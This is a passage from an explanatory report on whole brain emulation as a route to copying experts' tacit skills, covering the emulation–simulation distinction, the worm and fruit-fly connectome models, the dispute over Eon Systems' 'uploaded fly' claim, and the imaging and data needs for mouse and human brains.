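# Whole brain emulation as a way to widen access to expertise: requirements, risks and questions of identity

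## What whole brain emulation is and why it is linked to expertise

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain. Science fiction usually calls this uploading. Nobody has done it for a human being or any other mammal, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. The idea attracts wider interest partly because a working copy of an expert's brain would presumably know what the expert knows, and software is easy to duplicate. The extent to which this is true depends first on what counts as an emulation.

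### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the term to brains. An emulation matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation can match them by any means.

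They also give a formal version. Take a system with a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, depending on the input I, and that produces an output O by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Choosing G so that the outputs match is not enough. Applied strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's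 own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Suppose someone trains a large language model, an AI system that learns to continue text, on one person's diary. The model may well write in that person's style and express that person's views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The reason they give is that a diary holds far less information than one would need to work out the state of the writer's brain. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it leaves open how much useful knowledge a much richer record might carry. Still, knowledge that an expert has never put into words would be missing from a written record, just as the childhood memory is missing from the diary.

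The phrase "digital twin" tends to blur the distinction between simulation and emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford team plans to train an AI model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. One of the team's main instruments, functional MRI, measures blood oxygenation and flow and cannot pick out single neurons. The model would be a simulation even if it predicted the scans well.

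### What a model would have to reproduce

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a brain, mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while the worm *C. elegans*, which neuroscientists often study, has about 300 in its whole body. One neuron influences another at a junction called a synapse, and the synapse's strength is the size of that influence. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection.

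A connectome records a brain's wiring at one moment, but that wiring changes. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and new ones form while others disappear. This plasticity is how a brain learns. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, also change how whole groups of neurons respond to their ordinary inputs, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) studied a circuit that controls one stage of a fruit fly's development. They point out that wiring diagrams often give limited insight into what a network does, partly because neuromodulators can reconfigure the circuit.

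According to Zanichelli and colleagues, building an emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording the activity of a living brain, neuron by neuron. A wiring map shows which neurons are connected but leaves many quantities open, such as how readily a given cell fires. Researchers use some recordings to set those quantities and others to check the finished model. The second is mapping the brain's structure, which requires a destructive scan. Technicians chemically fix the brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice (newer methods instead swell the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses). Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The third is running the model on a computer, ideally in a real or simulated body, so that its behaviour can also serve as evidence of its accuracy.

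These capabilities are advancing unevenly. Researchers can keep dead tissue under a microscope for as long as the work takes, which they can't do with a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore have to infer much of what its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

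When does a model qualify? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same work, set out what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of individual synapses, constrains it.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which have no shape but do take in signals and fire. The usual example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold.
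- It works on the timescale of single spikes.

In the main text of the report, a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons; in the web edition, it must include 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Meeting either set of criteria makes a model a candidate, but how accurately it matches the real brain is measured separately.

That list omits plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model whose synapse strengths never change could apparently pass as a minimal emulation and yet be unable to learn anything. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) gives a longer list of necessary parts that includes plasticity, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. He adds that no existing model has everything on it. His list is the relevant one for a copy of an expert.

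### The 2008 roadmap

Much of this framework goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom, whose roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They added to long-standing speculation about uploading by breaking the problem into engineering requirements and setting out the assumptions that would have to be true for it to be solvable.

The most important of these assumptions is scale separation, the idea that there is a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, below which the particulars stop mattering for behaviour. Computers have such a level. An emulator of an old games console can ignore the currents in the chips because the logic does not depend on their details. According to the paper, whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the level somewhere between networks of spiking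 neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell. The question is still open. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

The roadmap also orders its success criteria into levels, which is useful because people who talk about "emulating a brain" often have different levels in mind.

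| Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: parts list, complete scan, brain database | A full inventory of the brain's components, matched to a scan. This is raw material and not yet an emulation |
| 3: functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4: species-generic emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and capacity to learn |
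| 5: individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of that brain's memories and skills |
| 6a: social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, for example to do every task in a job |
| 6b: mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c: personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the person whose brain it was |

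Sandberg and Bostrom confine their analysis to levels 1 to 5. They include level 6 for its philosophical interest and concede that its relation to the lower levels is not obvious. A copy of an expert must reach at least level 5, because a level 4 emulation could learn surgery as a human can but would not already know it.

### The argument about expertise

The usual reason given for emulating experts, when they can already write books and give lectures, is that some of their knowledge is tacit, a term that comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) starts from the observation that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how it works. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but medical students can't use the list until they have learned to recognise the diseases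 through practice at the bedside.

Polanyi's explanation is that in a skilled performance we rely on many particulars, such as muscle movements or the features of a face, while attending to the whole they make up. We know the particulars only through what they contribute to the whole, and when we turn our attention to them the performance fails, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball. Studying the movements one by one can help in training, but the learner still has to discover the knack of combining them, which no instruction contains.

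*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, emergency surgery that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the teaching and compared it with a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge steps, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The researchers then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a structured method of questioning. The experts described 44% of the steps before prompting and 66% with prompting.

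The study is small, covering only three experts and one operation. Its reference list also came from interviews with surgeons, so every step on it is one that some surgeon could put into words. The study can therefore measure knowledge that experts forget to mention, but not knowledge that nobody can state, which is the kind Polanyi meant and the kind the case for emulation most depends on.

Interviewing experts is a much cheaper way to recover the steps they forget to mention than scanning their brains. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons about the same operation, combined their answers into a course and randomly assigned 26 students and junior surgeons to that course or the usual one. Those who took the new course averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed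 the operation on a model, against 15.14 for the others. The interviews may not explain the whole difference, because the groups had different instructors and the new course was taught by one of the surgeons interviewed. Still, careful questioning seems to recover a good part of what experts leave out, and the special promise of emulation is to capture the rest.

With that qualification, the argument runs as follows:

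1. Much of what experts know is tacit.
2. Books, lectures and interviews pass on only what an expert can state, so they lose part of it.
3. The expert's brain holds the skill whether or not the expert can describe it, so a sufficiently faithful copy of the brain would have the skill too.
4. Software can be copied, so many people could consult an expert whom at present only a few can reach.

Emulation differs from every kind of teaching at the third step. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulator's builders would need a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which those parts affect one another. They stress that the builders would not need to understand the brain as a whole. Nobody, including the diagnostician, would have to know how the diagnostician recognises the disease. On the fourth step, the roadmap suggests that the economic effects of "copyable brains"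 could be immense, citing the economist Robin Hanson, whose version of the argument is about labour more than access to advice.

### What would have to be true

The argument needs several further conditions, and the cases that follow test them.

The scan has to capture the skill. The leading hypothesis, which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces to the psychologist Donald Hebb, is that a memory consists of a specific pattern of synaptic strengths. If that is right, and the pattern can be read from dead tissue, a good enough scan would contain it. But researchers have still not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity, even though its wiring diagram is well established. Davy Deng, another researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, concludes from this that wiring alone is not enough information. Even a successful emulation could contain no one's expertise. Schons expects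 the first ones to be generic, because researchers will pool data from many individuals.

The model also has to run and keep learning. Polanyi notes that diagnosticians keep improving with practice, and a consultant who could remember nothing about a new patient would be of limited use. Manual skills also depend on the body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a model of the brain and some parts of the body would suffice, but a surgeon's copy could not show much of its skill without a substitute for the surgeon's hands, with feeling in the fingertips.

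Whole brain emulation widens access to expertise only if an hour of an emulated expert's time is cheap enough for people who cannot get an hour with the original expert. Copying the emulation file costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs its own computing power.

Finally, the copy has to be willing to cooperate, and it has to be ethical to ask it to. An emulation with most of an expert's memories would probably have most of the expert's wishes too, including views about working for strangers indefinitely. If it is conscious, it may have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and can be wronged. Linssen and Koene (2025) raise this question in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, but the two big technical surveys, from 2008 and 2025, both set ethics aside. On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, every level up to 6a, an emulation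 that can do a person's job, requires no strong assumptions about the nature of mind, but level 6b does. An emulated doctor could therefore be seeing patients before anyone knew whether it could be wronged.

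## The worm and the fruit fly: what models built from complete wiring diagrams can do

A copy of an expert is only useful if the scan captures what the expert's brain can do. Researchers can already test this on a small scale in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, because both have complete wiring diagrams.

### Why the worm is still unsolved

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of how these neurons connect, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. Forty years later, no one has built a faithful emulation of the worm.

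Part of the reason is that the images show where two neurons meet and how many synapses join them, but not how strong a synapse is or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron). Modellers have to guess both. In *The digital sphinx*, for instance, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used the number of synapses to set the strength of each of the worm's connections and inferred the sign from the chemical that the sending neuron releases. They also had to choose a rule for turning a neuron's input into output, since most of the worm's neurons respond by degrees rather than firing spikes.

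Other signals bypass the synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue and can act on cells with no mapped connection to the neuron that released them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine also spread beyond the synapse.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to switch on single neurons in the heads of living worms and recorded which other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models built on the anatomy. Some signals depended on neuropeptide release, so at least part of the mismatch comes from signalling outside synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues say that, given the worm results, they expect their own model of the fly's brain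 to do badly wherever such signals are common.

One of the most complete worm models is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It joins a detailed model of 136 neurons, including their shapes, to a soft virtual body in a simulated fluid. The modellers adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings from real worms. The virtual worm then zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But 136 neurons is only 45% of the worm's total, short of the 90% that a "whole brain" model needs. The finished model also has no rule by which experience changes its synapses, so it can't learn where food usually is.

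Davy Deng, the MIT researcher who concluded from work on the worm that wiring alone is not enough, told the McGovern Institute that he would add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves. Both are easier to get from a small transparent worm than from almost any other animal. Even so, the fruit fly turned out to be closer to a working model for a few simple behaviours, despite having several hundred times as many neurons.

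### A fly brain in two equations

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the brain of one adult female fruit fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and around 50 million synapses, according to the University of Vermont. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years.

Shiu and colleagues turned a version of this map with 127,400 neurons into a running model. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each governed by two equations:

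dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is the voltage it returns to when nothing disturbs it, and g is the input it has recently received. The first equation makes the voltage drift towards V_rest + g, at a pace set by T. The second makes the input fade, at a pace set by τ. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by a weight w:

w = (number of synapses) × (+1 if the sender excites, −1 if it inhibits) × W_syn

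The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts (mV). Then v drops back to its resting value of −52 mV, and the neuron can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

The numbers in these equations come from four sources. The connectome supplies the synapse counts. The signs come from other researchers' predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, based on the same kind of electron microscope images. The voltages and time constants (T is 20 ms and τ is 5 ms) come from earlier recordings and models, and are the same for every neuron. Shiu and colleagues tuned only one constant, W_syn, which is the effect of a single synapse. They set it to 0.275 mV because at that value, driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

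Suppose neuron A excites neuron B through 80 synapses, and B is at rest. One spike from A adds 80 × 0.275 = 22 mV to B's input g. B's voltage starts to climb, but the input fades four times faster than the voltage can follow it. Solving the two equations gives B's rise above rest, t milliseconds after the spike arrives:

v − V_rest = (22 / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The rise peaks at about 3.5 mV after 9 ms. B needs a rise of 7 mV to reach its threshold, so it does not fire. If A keeps firing every 10 ms, the second spike raises B to about 6.2 mV and the third pushes it past the threshold. A and B would need to share about 162 synapses for a single spike to be enough.

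Now suppose A inhibits B instead. B's voltage falls by 3.5 mV, but nothing else happens because B wasn't firing. This is a weakness of the model, because every neuron in it is silent until stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire all the time, so inhibiting them affects neurons downstream.

The model is also slow. Simulating one second of activity takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

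### What the model predicted

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity reached MN9 in every run. They then shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, and MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. So the result depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the size of the network.

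The other tests compared the model with living flies. In many of them, the researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a lamp can switch them on or off.

| Question | What the model predicted | How it compared with real flies |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten cell types already linked to feeding respond to sugar? | All ten | Correct for all ten |
| Which of those ten can trigger feeding when switched on? | Eight | All ten can |
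| Which of 106 cell types lift the proboscis when switched on? | 11 of them | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Which cell types does a fly need in order to respond to water? | Six of the 11 that the researchers tested | Silencing five of the six reduced the response, as did silencing one of the other five |
| Which of two groups of touch neurons strongly activates a key grooming neuron? | Only the first | Correct |

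The grooming result shows why it helps to run a model instead of just reading the map. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons at the base of the antennae fire. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by synapse counts alone, both groups should activate it. The model predicted that the second group would mostly fail to do so, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The likely reason is that the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons, though nobody had tested this explanation in a living fly. Grooming is also a more independent test of the model than feeding, because the researchers had tuned W_syn on the feeding circuit.

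Another prediction went against earlier work suggesting that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies then found the same pattern, with feeding suppressed when the sugar was dilute but not when it was concentrated.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. The screen of 106 cell types inflates that figure. Only 14 of them made flies lift the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87% on the screen, compared with 95% for the real model. Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one tuned constant.

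The model's mistakes fit what a wiring map leaves out. It failed on a cell type called Phantom, which apparently works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent. The model also failed on another cell type, Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea relies on chemical signals the model doesn't include.

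The model's results depend more on which neurons are assumed to excite and which to inhibit than on the exact value of W_syn. Raising or lowering W_syn by 30% cut the accuracy only to 88% or 85%. About a quarter of the fly's neurons appear to release glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit in flies, but is treated in the model as always inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as always excitatory instead, bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

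The evidence therefore supports the claim that wiring, plus a good guess at each neuron's sign (excitatory or inhibitory), is enough to predict which neurons take part in some short, inborn reflexes. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's absolute firing rates, and they compare only broad differences between conditions. Of the requirements for a minimal brain emulation, the model has the connectome, the point neurons and the timescale, but it barely represents the diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and their sign.

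### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate human brains, made a much stronger claim that reached millions of people. Philip Shiu is now the company's head of engineering. One of its founders posted a video of a virtual fly that walks across a sandy arena, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats a piece of banana. On 8 March the chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and was, in the company's view, "a real uploaded animal".

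Two days later the company explained how the fly worked in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It had joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two run in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. The fly touches sugar, say, or imaginary dust collects on its antennae. The program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
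2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two called DNa01 and DNa02 control turning and one called oDN1 controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movements of the joints. The fly moves, its senses change, and the loop starts again.

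The controllers in the fourth step produce most of the walking. They had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only has to signal when to go and which way to turn. Eon Systems compares its chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict a good deal about the car without simulating the engine. But a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. The company also set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body.

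A third model, of the fly's visual system, supplied the brain with input from the virtual eyes. Eon Systems describes this activity as "somewhat decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does.

Neither Andregg's announcement nor the company's technical post defines what the 91% measures. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complaining that the figure was still unexplained after the second post. The most likely source is the 2024 paper, where 91% of the tested predictions agreed with experiments. Andregg credits the figure to the connections, their weights, their signs and the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are the components of the 2024 model. If so, the figure mostly measures how well a brain model with no body predicts which neurons respond or trigger a reflex. It would not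 mean that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time, which is how most people would read it.

Andregg mentioned some limitations in the announcement. The FlyWire scan didn't include the body, so Eon Systems could not trace the motor neurons that move it. The model also has no plasticity, so the fly "cannot form long-term memories". The technical post adds that the model mostly lacks hunger, hormones and other internal states, which change how a real fly responds to the same taste or touch. It warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

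These admissions did not satisfy the critics. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon Systems, objected to the announcement itself, even though he wants uploading to work. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he had advised the company not to say it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence, and later accused it of trying to steal a victory that belongs to future researchers.

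In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist who writes about brain preservation, points out that a real fly's ventral nerve cord turns the brain's commands into coordinated steps. The cord corresponds to our spinal cord and has about 15,000 neurons, and Eon Systems simulated none of them. He argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the simulated fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. He still considers the work useful engineering, and says that fly researchers would not have objected to a more modest description of it.

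The third objection, from the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), is that a body model with built-in balance and gait can hide a faulty brain model by turning even badly timed signals into neat steps. The simple arena makes this worse, since there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to compare its neurons' activity with a living fly's. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, suggests checking whether the model has a working version of the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, and whether it carries the memories of an individual fly.

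Eon Systems qualified its description but did not withdraw the claim. Andregg told The Verge that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" and that there are different levels of uploading. Shiu went further in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

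Andregg has a point that emulation comes in degrees, and Sandberg and Bostrom also divide it into levels. But Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that if a model containing some real wiring counts as a partial upload, then the 2024 brain model was already one, along with many others that nobody has called uploads. Eon's fly also falls short of individual emulation, the level that matters for expertise. An individual emulation has to carry one particular animal's memories and skills, but Eon's fly combines one animal's wiring with a body and a visual model that come from other flies.

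Mindplex's writer agrees that "uploaded" was overhype but thinks the attempt and its early results are worth celebrating. The demonstration showed that the pieces can run together in a loop, which is useful to anyone who wants to build a better one. But it adds little to the 2024 paper's evidence about what the wiring can do.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues made the same criticism with an experiment. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, they released a preprint describing a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly controlled by the wiring of a worm. The journal eLife published a version with reviewers' comments in August 2026.

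They started with the worm's 302 neurons and a physics model of a fly's body. The body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of its legs and torso and how these are changing. The researchers fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a random mixture, without regard to what each neuron does in a worm. They then placed an artificial neural network, which they call a decoder, between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a network tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Movements that matched recordings of real walking flies earned a higher score.

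The sphinx walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The researchers call the model "biologically meaningless" and say that we can learn nothing about either animal from it.

If a model walks like a fly whether it has a fly's brain or a worm's, its walking is very weak evidence that the brain is modeled correctly. The decoder was flexible enough to learn walking from almost any varied signal from the worm's neurons.

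This does not show that Eon's fly works the same way. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to fit the pieces together, but the company's own post describes hand-chosen mappings and walking controllers that had learned by imitation. An eLife reviewer noted that Eon Systems had published no paper or code, so Brunton and colleagues were arguing against something that had not been clearly defined. But the same reasoning applies however the body learned to walk, because in both cases the skill was mostly outside the wiring.

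The reviewers judged the evidence for the basic point to be solid but found gaps. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's wiring equally well, but they did not test this, and a reviewer asked them to. Two reviewers also pointed out that worms wriggle and flies step rhythmically, so the decoder may have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. One of them suspected that the approach would be harder with less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how anyone would detect a meaningless model without already knowing it was meaningless.

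Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers who combine connectomes with deep learning should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. The 2024 fly paper reports a similar control, in which scrambling the wiring made the response disappear. It also reports predictions about particular neurons that were then tested in living flies. The sphinx can't be tested this way because its neurons don't correspond to particular neurons in a fly.

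This is a useful standard for judging any future emulation of a person. A copy that talks and moves like a surgeon might get its fluency from trained parts that its builders added around the brain model. To show that the skill came from the scan, they would have to damage or swap the scanned part and see whether the skill disappeared.

### The male fly and the video games

FlyWire covers only the brain, which was one excuse for letting the body model do the walking. That excuse no longer applies, because on 3 September 2026 *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Researchers at Google produced it with a team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It took about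 a decade to make, and people still had to spend years checking the neurons that the software traced.

The map of the male fly includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. They can also compare it with the maps of females. Where the sexes don't differ, the comparison begins to show how much the wiring varies from one fly to another, which anyone hoping to copy a particular individual would need to know.

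Within days, hobbyists were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo describes how the developer Alex Wormuth feeds each frame of the shooting game Doom to the model's sensory neurons and translates its activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a kind of training signal. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the map to Super Mario 64 and posted a video in which Mario jumps and repeatedly walks into walls. Others posted simulated flies playing Minecraft, controlling a robot and, supposedly, trading cryptocurrency.

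Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about brains and AI, looked for the code behind these projects and found that most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a popular demonstration of a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it had been overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. It made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome, much as Brunton and colleagues had done on purpose, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until the game went well. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point".

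The dopamine signal in the Doom project raises a separate problem, because dopamine can teach a real fly only by changing its synapses, and the 2024 model has no rule for changing synapses. Without such a rule, stimulating a model's dopamine neurons has no lasting effect. Mineault notes that people are experimenting with more realistic learning and thinks some real science may come of it. He also flatly tells viewers who felt uneasy about how people were treating the virtual flies that the models are not conscious.

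For now, Mineault considers a full loop from the senses to movement in an intact connectome to be "a research-grade problem". The nerve cord makes it possible to attempt one without borrowed walking controllers, but the signs and strengths of the connections, and the chemical signals, are still mostly guesses. He also gives a reason to be careful about extending the fly results to people. Fly brains are very similar from one individual to the next, and much of what they do comes from inborn wiring, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned. Feeding and grooming, the best successes so far, are things almost every fly can do. An expert's skill is valuable because most people don't have it, and none of these models has yet reproduced anything an individual fly had learned.

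## From a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex to one human brain: what scanning and running it would take

An expert's skill is mostly learned, and much of that learning changes the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody has mapped a whole cortex synapse by synapse, not even a mouse's. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, the largest pieces anyone had imaged and traced in that detail were about one cubic millimetre each, one from a mouse and one from a human.

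### Two cubic millimetres

Researchers in the MICrONS consortium, which formed in 2016, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes. They used calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope. Then they imaged a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex with electron microscopes. The cube holds about 120,000 neurons, and software has found 523 million synapses in it.

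That is 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and its wiring diagram is still far from finished. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The recordings are also incomplete, because the microscope took between six and ten pictures a second, too slow to detect individual spikes.

Emulation needs wiring and activity from the same animal, so this is the right kind of data. But the most publicised model of mouse vision learned from activity rather than wiring. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes this AI model from Stanford, which predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. According to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, it was trained on 900 minutes of recordings and can predict the responses of tens of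 thousands of neurons to new images. It also predicts anatomical features, such as a neuron's type and location, so the activity must carry some information about the anatomy. The model is still a simulation rather than an emulation, because it is trained to predict responses correctly and can do so without reproducing the mouse's own connections.

Other modellers have started from the neurons and guessed the wiring. The Blue Brain Project, which began before large connectomes existed, built a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons. Its researchers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The result matches the statistics of a rat's cortex without reproducing the wiring of any particular rat. Zanichelli and colleagues relay another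 criticism, that quite different settings for the neurons and synapses can produce the same overall activity. A model that matches the recordings may therefore still work differently from the real tissue.

The human cubic millimetre comes from a woman's temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104. The mouse cube has more than seven times as many neurons, so each human neuron has much more tissue around it for its own branches and those of its neighbours. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times as large as the human sample.

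### How much data, and how many microscopes

A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel. To trace the thinnest branches of a neuron, researchers want voxels about 10 nanometres on a side. A millimetre is a million nanometres, or 100,000 voxels, so a cubic millimetre contains 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15 voxels. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

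1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^21 voxels

At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Images of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take one exabyte (10^18 bytes), 2,400 times less. One method compresses electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing. At that rate, the human images would fill about 19 exabytes.

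Taking the images is harder than storing them. Electron microscopy produces sharp pictures but needs tissue in slices a few tens of nanometres thick. Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues think it would take 40 to 50 of the latest machines, which scan with 91 beams at once, to finish in that time. Even this may be too low, because the project they extrapolate from plans to use two such machines to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years. At that pace, a mouse brain would need 100 machines.

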